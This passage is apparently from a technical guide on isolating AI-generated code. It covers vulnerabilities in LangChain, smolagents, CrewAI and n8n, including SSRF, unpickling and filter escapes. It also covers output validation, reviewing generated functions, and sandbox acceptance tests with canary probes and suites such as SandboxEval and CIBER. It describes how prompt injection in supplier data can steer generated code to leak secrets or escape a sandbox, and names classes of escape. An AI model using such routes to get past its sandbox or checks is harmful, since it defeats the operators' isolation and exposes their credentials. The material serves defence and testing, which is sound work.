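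LangChain now looks up the domain name for each request, checks the resulting address, and connects to that same address, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35311*. Otherwise, an attacker's domain could point to a public address during the check and an internal one during the download. The maintainers also deprecated the function and told users to fetch the page themselves and pass in its text. Likewise, if the host passes in the exchange rates as a dictionary, the price list needs no host function.

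Arguments can also carry data out. `rate` accepts only three values, but a function that takes free text, such as a web search, would let the code put a customer's data in the query. Checking that the argument is a string doesn't prevent this. CaMeL addresses the problem by tracking where values come from.

### CVE-2026-2654: a permitted HTTP library

By default, smolagents' local executor does not permit the `requests` library, but developers often add it for agents that use the web. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-2654* explains that the executor then neither validates addresses nor filters outgoing traffic. A prompt injection can therefore make an agent call `requests.get` with an internal address, and the host will send the request.

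VulDB's *huggingface smolagents LocalPythonExecutor requests.post server-side request forgery* (2026), the official record, lists version 1.24.0 as affected and states that an exploit is public and that Hugging Face did not respond to the report. Whether this is a flaw in smolagents is debatable, since the developer has to permit a library made for sending requests. Still, the executor restricts so much else that a developer could easily assume it also restricts network access.

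Under CVSS 3.1, VulDB rates the flaw 6.3, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) rates it 9.8. As with CVE-2026-4963, Tenable assumes severe damage. A forged request can cause such damage if an internal service returns credentials or accepts commands without a password. Otherwise, the lower score is more realistic.

The fix is to leave `requests` off the import list and supply `rate` through the executor's `additional_functions` setting. Code that gets past the executor's check on dunder attributes could still reach `requests` through `rate`'s globals.

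### Exposing host objects name by name

A live object gives the code all of its ordinary methods. Suppose the host passes in a `Supplier` object so that the generated code can read the supplier's currency. The same object has an `api_key` attribute and a `delete()` method, and a rule against leading underscores blocks neither. In Monty, the developer names the parts that the code may use:

```python
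wrapper = ClassInstance(
    supplier, eager_attrs={'currency'}, allowed_methods={'discount'}
)
```

Pydantic's *Host Objects* explains that Monty sends the values of eager attributes along with the object. The developer can also list lazy attributes, which Monty requests from the host each time the code reads them. If the code tries to read an attribute that isn't exposed, such as `api_key`, it gets the same error as for one that doesn't exist. The code can assign new values to attributes, but this changes only its own copy of the object.

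Monty also accepts `'all'` instead of a list of names. This would expose every name that doesn't begin with an underscore, including `api_key` and any such secret added to the class later. `discount` runs on the host and needs the same argument checks as `rate`. If a permitted method returns a new wrapped object on every call, the host's memory use grows with each call. `max_memory` doesn't count that growth, but the limit on suspensions restricts it.

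For `map_row`, the host can simply pass in the string `supplier.currency`.

### Why unpickling a result can run code on the host

Python programs often exchange objects with pickle, which turns an object into bytes and rebuilds it later. A class can specify how to rebuild its objects by naming a function and its arguments, and Snyk explains that unpickling calls that function. An attacker can write bytes that name a function for running system commands. If code in a container returns those bytes and the host unpickles them, the command runs on the host, even though the code never broke the container's isolation. The Python documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and should only load trusted data.

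The remote executors in smolagents had this flaw. They run code in a container or a hosted sandbox but used pickle to exchange values with the host. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), a bug-bounty program rejected the report as out of scope, the vendor closed the case as a duplicate, and Zero Day Initiative published the flaw on 18 December 2025, nine days after reporting it.

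Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) lists version 1.25.0, released almost five months later, as the fix. Until then, users who had switched to a remote executor for safety were exposed to a flaw in how results were returned.

Since that version, smolagents has labelled each message as safe or pickled, rejected unlabelled messages and switched pickle off by default. If an object can't be safely converted to JSON, the executor raises an error. Developers can restore pickle with `allow_pickle=True`, but Hugging Face tells them to do so only if they fully trust the environment that runs the code, which they can't do when nobody has read the code.

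JSON is safer than pickle because it can only describe text, numbers, true, false, null, lists and dictionaries, and parsing it never calls a function named in the data. JSON turns tuples into lists, and the code has to convert dates to text, but `map_row` returns only strings and whole numbers, so its results pass through JSON unchanged. OpenSSF's *CWE-502*, part of a secure-coding guide for Python, recommends pickle only where the design allows no text-based alternative.

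Monty has its own list of value types that can cross the boundary, including dates and exact decimals. If the generated code returns an instance of a class it defined, the host receives a read-only record of the class's name and the object's attributes. The host can't call the object's methods, and comparing two such records never runs generated code.

### Checking a result before using it

JSON ensures that a result is plain data, but the data can still have the wrong form. The host should apply its byte limit before parsing the text, because parsing uses the host's own memory. It can then check each row:

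```python
import re

FIELDS = {'sku': str, 'unit_cents': int, 'quantity': int}

def check_row(out):
    if type(out) is not dict or len(out) != len(FIELDS):
        raise ValueError('expected a dictionary with three fields')
    for name, kind in FIELDS.items():
        if type(out.get(name)) is not kind:
            raise ValueError(f'{name} is missing or has the wrong type')
    if not re.fullmatch('[A-Z0-9]{1,20}', out['sku']):
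        raise ValueError('sku is malformed')
    if not 0 < out['unit_cents'] <= 10_000_000:
        raise ValueError('price out of range')
    if not 0 <= out['quantity'] <= 1_000_000:
        raise ValueError('quantity out of range')
```

The function compares exact types because `isinstance` would accept `True` as an integer. With plain `exec()`, `isinstance` would also accept a subclass of `str` whose methods the model wrote, and those methods could run in the host when the host compares or prints the value.

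The pattern for `sku` keeps out long text, spreadsheet formulas and fragments of database commands. Hostile code could still hide a short secret in 20 letters and digits. The host can prevent this by computing the SKU itself, removing the hyphens from the product code, instead of taking the SKU from the generated code.

A validation library can replace most of `check_row`, but its defaults may be too lenient. By default, Pydantic converts the string `'123'` to an integer and ignores extra fields, so a faulty function can pass unnoticed. The settings `strict=True` and `extra='forbid'` make it reject both.

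### Scripts that stop halfway

Suppose a generated script calls a host function, `save_price`, for every row and stops at row 70,000 because a price is missing. Stopping the script doesn't undo its changes, so the database now holds 69,999 new prices, and the rest are old. A second run is harmless here, since it writes the same prices again. But if the script raises existing prices by 5%, a second run raises the first 69,999 a second time.

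*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prevents some half-finished runs by checking a whole piece of generated code before any of it runs. LACUNA is a way of writing agents in Scala, a language whose compiler checks types. The program specifies the type of result it needs, the model writes code to produce it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program. If the check fails, none of the code runs, and the model gets the compiler's errors to try again.

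In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as an integer. Its code subtracts 50 but then returns a string. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100. Python's `exec()` would run the subtraction before any error appeared.

How often the compiler rejects code depends on the model and the task. It rejected 8.6% of deepseek-v4-flash's attempts on a benchmark of research questions and 22.4% in simulated retail conversations. It rejected 89% of attempts by the weaker gemini-3.1-flash-lite in telecom conversations. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. LACUNA's success rate on 392 customer-service tasks was 76.0%, 14 percentage points below the 90.0% their table reports for ordinary tool calling with the same model, though they describe the two as on par.

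The check also can't detect in advance that a price is missing at row 70,000. If accepted code fails or runs out of time, the changes it has already made remain. LACUNA can restrict which host functions the code may use, but Zhao and colleagues concede that an attacker can still misuse whatever the developer grants. In their tests, prompt injections succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with gemini-2.5-pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high.

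A mapping function should have no side effects. It receives a row and returns a row, and the host saves nothing until every result has passed its checks. The host can then write all the rows in one database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. After a failure, the host discards the results and starts again.

Some agent scripts need to take actions, such as sending emails. The host functions they call can add each proposed action to a list, which the host checks and carries out after the script finishes. This doesn't work if the script needs the result of one action to choose the next.

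### Wrong and manipulated mappings

No sandbox can tell that "1.250 EUR" means 1,250 euros. The price that `map_row` returns for it, 125 cents, even passes `check_row`. The host needs further checks that compare the output with the input and with earlier lists:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 rows in and out, with no duplicate SKUs | Lost rows, and different products that end up with the same code | Wrong values |
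| Total quantity and total price for each supplier | Large or widespread errors | A few wrong prices |
| Each price against the product's previous price | Misplaced decimal points | New products, small changes |
| Held-out examples | Misread formats | Formats missing from the examples |

`map_row` can create duplicates because it removes hyphens. `A-117` and `A1-17` both become `A117`, so one product would overwrite the other in the database.

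Checking the total is more likely to reveal the error when more rows are wrong. Suppose 200 prices are written as "1.250 EUR" and the other 99,800 average 20 euros. The correct total is 2,246,000 euros, but `map_row` gives 1,996,250. That is 11% too low, which should stand out against last month's list. With only 20 such prices, the total is about 1% too low, which could pass for ordinary variation. Comparing each price with the product's previous price would catch all of these errors except those for new products.

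Held-out examples are rows that a person has converted by hand and the model has never seen. Choosing them at random is a poor way to find rare formats. If 200 of the 100,000 rows have a rare format, a random sample of 150 will miss all of them about 74% of the time (0.998 to the power of 150). It is better to group the prices by format, by replacing every digit with a 9, and have the person convert at least one row from each group. For example, "12,50 EUR" becomes "99,99 EUR" and "1.250 EUR" becomes "9.999 EUR".

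These checks are weaker against deliberate manipulation. If hostile code raises only a rival supplier's prices by 3%, the change looks like an ordinary price increase. The host can test for this by swapping the product codes between rows and running the function again, because the product code should not affect the price. Better still, the host can give the function only the price string, which leaves it little to identify the supplier by.

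### Generating once and reusing the reviewed function

The example's version of `map_row` is seven lines long, so a person can read it in a minute, and a condition on particular product codes would stand out. Zhao and colleagues also argue that human review or tests remain necessary, because code can have the right types and still do the wrong thing.

If next month's price list has the same format, the shop doesn't need a new function. It can generate `map_row` once, run the checks, have someone review the source, and store that version with its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Before each run, the host calculates it again:

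```python
import hashlib

digest = hashlib.sha256(source.encode()).hexdigest()
if digest != APPROVED['supplier-prices']:
    raise RuntimeError('map_row has changed since its review')
```

A person who can change the stored function must not be able to change `APPROVED`. Pydantic similarly warns that a checksum that arrives with an untrusted Monty snapshot proves nothing about who made the snapshot.

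Reusing a generated function avoids the cost of another model call, but the greater benefit is security. Next month's supplier text never reaches a model, so an instruction hidden in it can't change the code. The same list also gives the same result, which makes errors easier to trace. LACUNA also supports reuse. The model writes a function once, when a program requests it, and later calls need neither the model nor the compiler.

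The reviewed function should still run in the sandbox with its limits and output checks, since a reviewer can miss something and new data can trigger an old mistake. If a supplier introduces a new price format, the host should hold back those rows until someone has reviewed a new version of the function. The hash covers only the source of `map_row`, so the shop also needs to pin the versions of the interpreter and any packages the function uses, and rerun the held-out examples whenever it upgrades them.

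## What agent frameworks do by default

An agent framework is a library or service that connects a model to tools and runs the loop between them. Many frameworks include a way to run generated code, and a developer in a hurry will keep its default isolation. If the shop built its price-list job on a framework and kept the defaults, those settings would determine what a hostile `map_row` could reach.

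Several of these defaults changed during 2026. smolagents still uses its local executor unless the developer chooses another with the `executor_type` argument. In Hugging Face's security guide, `executor_type="e2b"` sends the code to E2B's hosted sandbox.

CrewAI, a framework for groups of agents that share a task, removed its own Code Interpreter tool in version 1.14.0, released on 7 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The tool's old documentation page, *Code Interpreter*, now recommends E2B or Modal, another hosted service.

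n8n is an automation platform in which users connect steps, called nodes, into a workflow. Code can run there in two places. An expression is a short piece of JavaScript in a node's settings, such as one that puts a supplier's name in the subject of an email. A Code node holds a longer program in JavaScript or Python, so `map_row` would normally go there. The two have separate boundaries, which n8n's *Expression engine* and n8n's *Set up task runners* describe.

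AG2, which grew out of Microsoft's AutoGen, offers several code executors. According to AG2, some run code directly on the host and others run it in a container or a cloud service.

| Framework | Default boundary | Stronger option | Maintainers' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | Its own evaluator, in the host process | Docker, E2B, Modal or Blaxel | The local executor is not a security sandbox |
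| CrewAI | No code runner of its own since version 1.14.0 | Tools that use E2B or Daytona sandboxes | Use a dedicated sandbox service |
| n8n expressions on the server | A V8 isolate since version 2.35.0, none before | n8n recommends keeping the default | The older `legacy` engine has no isolation |
| n8n expressions in the editor | None | QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, compiled to WebAssembly | n8n strongly recommends QuickJS |
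| n8n Code node | A child process of n8n | A separately launched runner | Always use the separate runner in production |
| AG2 | Depends on the executor the developer picks | Docker or the YepCode cloud service | Local execution is not for production |

n8n's Code node has the oddest default, because n8n itself advises against it. The child process is called internal mode, and the separate runner is called external mode. In internal mode, n8n warns, anyone who can edit a workflow could potentially read the database, the encryption key and the stored credentials. It accepts internal mode as a way to save hosting costs only on isolated instances. n8n has deprecated internal mode and plans to remove it, but a new installation still starts with it.

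### What the stronger options leave to the developer

A developer who chooses a stronger executor still has to configure it. smolagents' `DockerExecutor` starts a Jupyter kernel, a program that runs Python on request, inside a container. The host sends code to the kernel through a network port, so `--network none` from the earlier Docker command would cut off the host too. The developer has to block outgoing connections another way, for example with a firewall rule. Memory limits and the other safe settings can go in `container_run_kwargs`, which is empty by default.

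The developer also decides what goes into the sandbox. In smolagents 1.9.2, `executor_type` did not yet work for an agent that manages other agents, so the example in Hugging Face's guide ran the entire agent inside E2B and passed in the user's access token. A prompt injection could have copied that token without escaping the sandbox. It is safer to keep the agent's loop and model calls on the host and send only the generated code to the sandbox.

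CrewAI's replacement tools separate jobs well by default, but this makes them slower. E2B's tools for CrewAI create a sandbox for every call and close it afterwards. If an agent sent the price list in 100 batches, it would need 100 sandboxes, which would take about 2.5 minutes in total to start, based on Pydantic's figures. Setting `persistent=True` keeps one sandbox for all the calls, which is fine when they all process the same customer's list.

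A persistent sandbox needs more care, though. The application has to close it, even after a failure. Its overall timeout starts when the tool creates or connects to the sandbox and does not restart after each call, so a long job can lose its sandbox before it finishes.

CrewAI's *Daytona Sandbox Tools* describes three tools for Daytona, another sandbox service: one runs Python, one handles files, and one runs any shell command. `map_row` needs only the Python tool. Leaving out the shell tool prevents mistakes more than attacks, since Python code can usually start other programs inside the sandbox.

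### How CrewAI fell back to a weaker sandbox

CrewAI's old Code Interpreter ran generated Python in a Docker container when it could. A developer enabled it by adding the tool to an agent or by setting `allow_code_execution=True`. Each run then went as follows:

1. The tool checked whether Docker was available.
2. If it was, the tool started a container, installed any packages the model had asked for, and ran the code there.
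3. If it wasn't, the tool ran the code in SandboxPython, a restricted Python environment outside any container.
4. The agent got the output and continued.

The tool wrote its choice to standard output, but the job did not fail, so the choice could go unnoticed. SandboxPython was much weaker than a container. It relied on a module blacklist that omitted `ctypes`, the standard module for calling C functions. Python's restrictions don't apply to those functions, so code that can call them can do anything the host's account can.

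CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) treats this as two vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-2275 is the fallback to an environment that permits calls to C functions. CVE-2026-2287 is the failure to make sure that Docker is still running while the agent works. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) rates the severity of the first at 9.6, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) rates the second at 9.8.

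CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker at the start of every execution and that its documentation described the fallback. Both points are true, but they don't answer the objection, because the check only determined which isolation boundary to use and never stopped the job. CrewAI conceded that users may expect Docker isolation throughout a deployment.

The shop could easily have run into this. Its developer tests the job on a laptop with Docker, where it works. In production, the application runs in a container without access to the Docker service, which is normally safer, but every price list then goes through SandboxPython. Docker can also stop overnight, and generated code without a memory or disk limit might cause that failure.

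The tool mounted the current working directory in the container, so the code could read any password file stored beside the application. The model also chose which packages to install, so a prompt injection could make it install a malicious one.

The same note from the CERT Coordination Center covers two flaws in other CrewAI tools. One tool read JSON files from any path (CVE-2026-2285). Others, which search documents for a model, fetched any web address, including internal ones (CVE-2026-2286). These tools are host functions, so a better code sandbox would not have prevented either flaw. An attacker could have combined all four flaws through prompt injection.

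The CERT Coordination Center notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and published its note on 30 March, when there was still no complete fix. CrewAI then planned to add `ctypes` to the blacklist and was considering an option to stop when Docker was missing. Eight days after the note, CrewAI removed the tool. That was the better decision, because a longer blacklist would still have allowed any dangerous module it omitted. Projects on older versions still have the tool.

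CrewAI took longer to get the checks on paths and web addresses right. It added them in version 1.14.0, fixed a redirect bypass in web-scraping tools in June, and in August tied the address checks to each redirect and to the actual IP address. The environment variable `CREWAI_TOOLS_ALLOW_UNSAFE_PATHS` can bypass the restrictions, so an administrator should make sure it isn't set.

A runner should fail closed, which means that it stops when its boundary is unavailable:

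```python
try:
    results = run_in_container(source, rows)
except ContainerUnavailable:
    postpone(job)      # never run the source here instead
```

`run_in_container` and `postpone` are placeholders for the shop's own functions. A price list that arrives an hour late does much less harm than a stolen database password.

### How code got past n8n's syntax filters

n8n's older expression engine passes the text of an expression to a JavaScript function that turns text into code, much as `exec()` does in Python. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, explains the checks that come first. n8n hides or empties dangerous global objects and searches the text for `.constructor`. It then parses the expression into a syntax tree, blocks properties such as `constructor` and `prototype`, and rewrites function calls so that they can't reach the real global objects.

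The `constructor` property gets so much attention because, on any JavaScript function, it refers to a function that creates new functions from text. Code that reaches it can create a second program that the filter doesn't check.

n8n's filter missed JavaScript's `with` statement, an old feature that the language's documentation discourages. Inside a `with` block, code can use an object's properties as if they were ordinary names. The filter checked for `constructor` only as a property, so it let the plain name through. Python's `match` statement causes a similar problem for filters that check attributes.

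This flaw is CVE-2026-1470, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.9. It was neither the first escape from n8n nor the last:

| Advisory | Where the code ran | What failed | Versions with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | Expressions | Isolation from the underlying runtime | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2025-68668 | Code node, Python in Pyodide | The Pyodide sandbox | 2.0.0 |
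| CVE-2026-0863 | Code node, native Python | Checks on string formatting and exceptions | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | Expressions | The check for `constructor` | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-27494 | Code node, native Python | Limits on certain built-in objects | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-65591 | Expressions, legacy engine | The syntax filter | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
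| CVE-2026-86083 | Expressions, legacy engine | Protection of a shared function | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

n8n responded to the first of these with what NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* calls additional safeguards on expressions. They did not hold for long. In a follow-up, n8n's *Security Advisory*, the company reported further escapes through expressions and repaired them in almost the same releases as CVE-2026-1470. According to the severity data in Corgea's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE*, an attacker needs only a low level of access and no help from another user.

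Attackers have exploited the first flaw, CVE-2025-68613. On 11 March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, with a repair deadline of 25 March. The record also links to a report by the security company Akamai on malware that targets n8n.

Python in the Code node went through a similar sequence. n8n first ran it in Pyodide, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) rates the escape from that version 9.9 in severity. n8n fixed this by replacing Pyodide with a runner for ordinary Python. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, the new runner was introduced as an option in version 1.111.0 and became the default in 2.0.0.

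The new runner also had a flaw, which JFrog's *n8n Python runner sandbox escape* (2026) rates 8.5. The runner blocked all imports by default and removed 22 built-ins, including `open`, `getattr` and `type`, but it still allowed the string method `format`. Code could use `format` to cause an `AttributeError` and then take the object itself from the error, which has been possible since Python 3.10.

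RestrictedPython had already fixed a leak through the same kind of exception in version 7.3, so developers of a new filter can save some trouble by reading the advisories for older ones. Nehorai concludes from these two flaws that small changes to a language can invalidate a filter's assumptions, and advises against relying on static checks alone.

A syntax whitelist that omitted `with` would have stopped the escape through `with`. The `load` function for `map_row` uses a syntax whitelist. But n8n users expect to write ordinary JavaScript in expressions, so n8n's whitelist would have had to permit much more syntax than `map_row` needs.

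All of these attacks require an account that can create or change workflows, and n8n advised, as a temporary measure, giving those rights only to fully trusted users. That advice doesn't help if a model writes the code, because the supplier's text in the prompt can determine what the Code node contains even if the shop's employee is trustworthy.

### What changes when code runs in the application's process

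Nehorai attributes the critical rating of CVE-2026-1470 to expressions running in n8n's main process. An escape therefore gave the attacker access to the whole installation, including its environment variables. The flaw also affected n8n's own cloud service.

The damage an escape from the Code node can cause depends on where its runner operates. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* explains that an escape from an internal runner could compromise the entire n8n host, while an escape from an external runner might let the attacker reach or affect other tasks on that runner. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) gives the same two outcomes for an escape from the JavaScript runner.

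External mode keeps an escaped program away from n8n's stored credentials, but it doesn't separate customers who share a runner. A company that converts lists for many shops would still need a separate runner for each.

Sharing a process also creates flaws that a filter can't easily catch. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes one in n8n's legacy engine. The engine used JavaScript's standard `JSON.stringify` function to write parts of the program text when it prepared an expression. An expression could replace that function with its own version, which the engine then called when preparing later expressions. The replacement could insert an attacker's code into the program text.

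The replacement of Python's `len` through an empty `exec()` dictionary worked in much the same way.

The lasting fix is to give expressions their own copies of built-in objects. In a V8 isolate, code that replaces `JSON.stringify` should change only the isolate's copy. n8n already offered an isolate when researchers found CVE-2026-65591. Corgea's *n8n* lists switching to the isolate as a temporary measure for people who could not upgrade immediately. Version 2.35.0 made the isolate the default on the server.

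The isolate also limits each expression to five seconds and each sandbox to 128 MiB of memory by default. These settings don't affect the legacy engine. A new default normally doesn't override an explicit setting, so an administrator who once selected `legacy` by hand should change it.

The editor is still exposed. It evaluates expressions in the user's browser to show a preview, and by default it does so without isolation. If someone opens a workflow that contains a hostile expression, the preview could run that code inside the n8n page. n8n has offered QuickJS for the editor since version 2.41.0. A self-hosted installation can set all three boundaries explicitly:

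```
N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external
N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE=vm
N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE_FRONTEND=quickjs
```

The first line also requires someone to set up the separate runner.

### Common practice and the remaining disagreement

By late 2026 these projects had moved towards keeping secrets and model calls in the application and running generated code in a separately launched container or hosted sandbox. smolagents, CrewAI, AG2 and n8n's Code node all support this. CrewAI dropped its own runner only after a researcher reported flaws in it, and had first planned to extend its blacklist. n8n likewise added safeguards to its expression filter before making the isolate the default.

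The maintainers still disagree about running code in the application's process. Hugging Face says only isolation from the local environment is secure, though it keeps the local executor as the default. AG2 accepts local execution for development and testing. CrewAI went furthest and removed its restricted Python along with the tool. Pydantic considers an interpreter like Monty enough for many agents.

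n8n decides by the type of code. It recommends a separate runner for programs in the Code node but a V8 isolate for expressions. There is a practical reason to treat expressions differently, since they are short and a workflow may evaluate thousands of them. A new container for each one would be far too slow.

None of these maintainers now recommends a syntax filter around a standard interpreter as the only protection against hostile code. They disagree about whether an engine built for isolation may share the application's process. For expressions that employees write, n8n's isolate is a sensible compromise between speed and safety. But the shop should use the separate runner for code that a model writes after reading suppliers' files, because n8n's main process may hold the credentials for every service the shop has connected to it.

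## Testing a sandbox before and after deployment

A job that ran in Docker on a developer's laptop could end up in CrewAI's weaker sandbox in production, and its output would have looked the same. Checking that `map_row` returns the right prices therefore reveals little about how well the runner restricts the code. Whoever approves a runner has to test it in the configuration the shop will use, with code that tries to access things the runner should block.

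That configuration can change the result. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that can run code in six ways, including Docker and a hosted sandbox. Its local option has no OS-level isolation, so an operator can't use a test in Docker to judge the local option. Claude Code, another agent in the study, has an OS-level sandbox that users have to switch on.

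### An acceptance procedure

Suppose the shop's runner checks the source with `load`, runs it in the Docker container described earlier, and checks each result with `check_row`. The person who signs it off should preferably not be its builder, and can work through seven steps:

1. Write down the versions and settings in use, and everything that generated code must not reach.
2. Plant canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate job uses: a fake password in the host's environment, a marker file on its disk, and a test server on the internal network.
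3. Run the denial tests on the host with no sandbox. Each one should reach its canary.
4. Run the same tests in the container, with the syntax check switched off.
5. Submit them through the complete runner.
6. Stop the Docker service and submit a harmless job.
7. Mark each test as pass, fail or inconclusive, and sign only if every test passes.

Step 3 catches broken tests. If the test server is down, the connection fails everywhere, and the network test seems to pass. Step 4 is necessary because `load` rejects a call to `open`. Without this step, the file test would never reach the container, and would pass even if the host's whole disk were mounted there.

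In their comparison of sandbox products, Andronchik and Lokhmakov also did not count an inconclusive result as a pass or a fail. This caution was justified because, in one product, 32 of the program's 33 threads had a system-call filter but the main thread did not. Testing only the main thread would have led to the wrong conclusion that the program had no filter.

This probe tests access to a file, a secret and the network:

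```python
import os, socket

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
        print(name, 'REACHED')
    except OSError as error:
        print(name, 'DENIED', error)

attempt('file', lambda: open('/srv/canary.txt').read())
attempt('network', lambda: socket.create_connection(('10.0.0.5', 8080), timeout=3))
environment = str(os.environ) + open('/proc/self/environ').read()
print('secret', 'REACHED' if 'canary-7f3a' in environment else 'DENIED')
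```

In step 4, Docker's `--entrypoint python` option can start the probe instead of the image's usual program. All other options should match those used in production.

The probe looks for the password in both `os.environ` and `/proc/self/environ`. A runner may delete the password from `os.environ` just before starting the generated code, but on Linux, `/proc/self/environ` still shows the environment the process started with. Red Hat (2026) used this file in a published attack test. In the test, a Git patch adds a harmless health check to a web application, but its commit message contains an instruction for the agent to read the file.

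A test can pass even when the limit it checks isn't working. `'x' * 10**12` fails on most machines even without a memory limit, because they don't have a terabyte of memory available. A better test fills 1 GB in small steps. The time-limit test should confirm that an endless loop has stopped running. If the host runs the `docker` command through `subprocess.run` with a timeout, Python kills that command when the timeout expires, but the container can keep running because the Docker service manages it separately.

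Testing for leaks between customers requires one job that leaves a marker everywhere it can write and a second job that searches for the marker. Pydantic had this kind of leak in the first round of Hack Monty, when participants read a fake secret that someone else had written. Even with `--read-only`, a Docker container has a small writable folder in memory, `/dev/shm`, which is acceptable if every customer gets a new container.

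The tester can also check whether the runner finishes checking the source before executing any of it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let it execute code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. For `map_row`, the tester can submit source whose first line is `A = int('x')` and whose last line imports a module. If the runner reports a failed conversion instead of forbidden syntax, it began executing the source before it had finished checking it.

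### Tests for escapes and past advisories

Each class of escape needs a test as well. A harmless version stops at the first forbidden step, so the tester doesn't need a working exploit:

| Class of escape | What the test source does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Class tree | Reads `__class__` from the price | `load` refuses it |
| Attribute name in text | Calls `format` with a template that names an attribute | `load` refuses it |
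| Call frame | Reads `gi_frame` from a generator | `load` refuses it |
| Module through a module | Reads `re.sys`, if the runner supplies `re` | `load` refuses it |
| Implicitly called method | Defines a class with a comparison method | `load` refuses it |
| Changed shared object | Assigns a new value to `row['price']` | The host's own row stays the same |
| Memory-safety bug | No harmless equivalent | No known unrepaired bug, and the container passes step 4 |

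`load` accepts the assignment to `row['price']` because it is ordinary syntax. The test passes only if the host gave the function a copy.

A runner that replaces dangerous functions with guarded ones also needs to be tested for whether generated code can undo the replacement. Hermetic has a public function, `uninstall_all()`, that restores the originals. Its maintainers added a sealed mode that disables this function, but they concede that code written to bypass the guards can still find the originals in memory.

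The tester should then write one test for every past advisory of each component (six for RestrictedPython). These tests show whether a later change has undone a fix, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the sandbox would stop new attacks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left such tests out of their study because each one covers a single exploit and not the type of bug behind it.

An attacker defeated one vm2 fix by adding a layer to the original attack, so each test based on an advisory needs variants. For CVE-2026-4963 in smolagents, the variants should try to read a dunder attribute with every kind of statement the executor supports, since the original attack used only a few.

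### SandboxEval

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, provide 51 handwritten Python tests for environments that run model-written code:

| Area | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the machine | 19 | Environment variables, running processes, file permissions |
| File system | 17 | Creating, moving, reading and executing files, changing their owner |
| Communication | 8 | DNS, HTTP, SSH, email, cloud storage |
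| Dangerous operations | 7 | Filling the disk, gaining root access, shutting down the system |

The team ran the tests on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with nearly all network traffic blocked. Every communication test and every dangerous operation failed, as intended. But the tests could read environment variables that included keys and IP addresses, so the team reviewed the configuration. On a research laptop, all the communication tests and the attempts to restart or shut down the machine succeeded.

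The suite is a good starting list for step 4, although it doesn't test escapes from a restricted interpreter. Rabin and colleagues also replaced many harmful actions with safer stand-ins. For example, instead of changing a file, they checked whether the code had permission to write to it. A stand-in can't show that a disk or memory limit works, so the shop should run the real action on a disposable machine. They also recorded "denied" whenever a test didn't return the expected result, so a broken test could look like a working defence. The run on the laptop shows that the communication tests do work.

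### Newer test suites

Most newer suites test the model along with its sandbox. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, sent 1,260 prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google that had hosted code interpreters. Each prompt asked for code that would use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space, and most disguised the request as ordinary work, such as calibrating a server. The models rarely refused, with refusal rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini.

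Newer models may refuse more often, but a runner shouldn't depend on that. The results are less informative about the sandboxes. Chua treats a timeout as a sign of possible resource exhaustion, but a timeout can also mean that the provider's time limit worked. The prompts are still useful for load tests if the tester measures what happens to the machine.

In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) inspect both the agent's reply and the environment after each attack. They argue that tests based on text alone can count an attack as a failure because the model wrote a refusal, even though harmful code ran. They tested six models in two code-interpreter agents. Attacks that described malicious code in words succeeded 62.5% of the time, and attacks that included the code itself succeeded 48.4% of the time. A filter that searches suppliers' cells for program code would therefore miss the more successful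 attacks.

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* is closer to a ready-made acceptance test. It runs inside any sandbox and reports what it can reach. The `--fast` option skips large folders, so it can miss sockets inside them, such as the one that controls Docker. The probe also doesn't protect its report from being changed by an agent. A tester should run the full scan directly rather than through an agent.

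None of this lets a buyer compare products fairly. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on execution security and found that researchers almost never tested isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. ShellSieve, one of the reviewed projects, used a language model to suggest ways around 1,709 command blacklists from GitHub, then tried those bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the blacklists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A builder whose runner still uses a blacklist could test it the same way.

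### What fuzzing, audits and bounties miss

A fuzzer runs a program on many random or altered inputs and checks for crashes. It is good at finding memory-safety bugs. But an escape through Python's classes doesn't crash the program, so an ordinary fuzzer would record it as a normal run.

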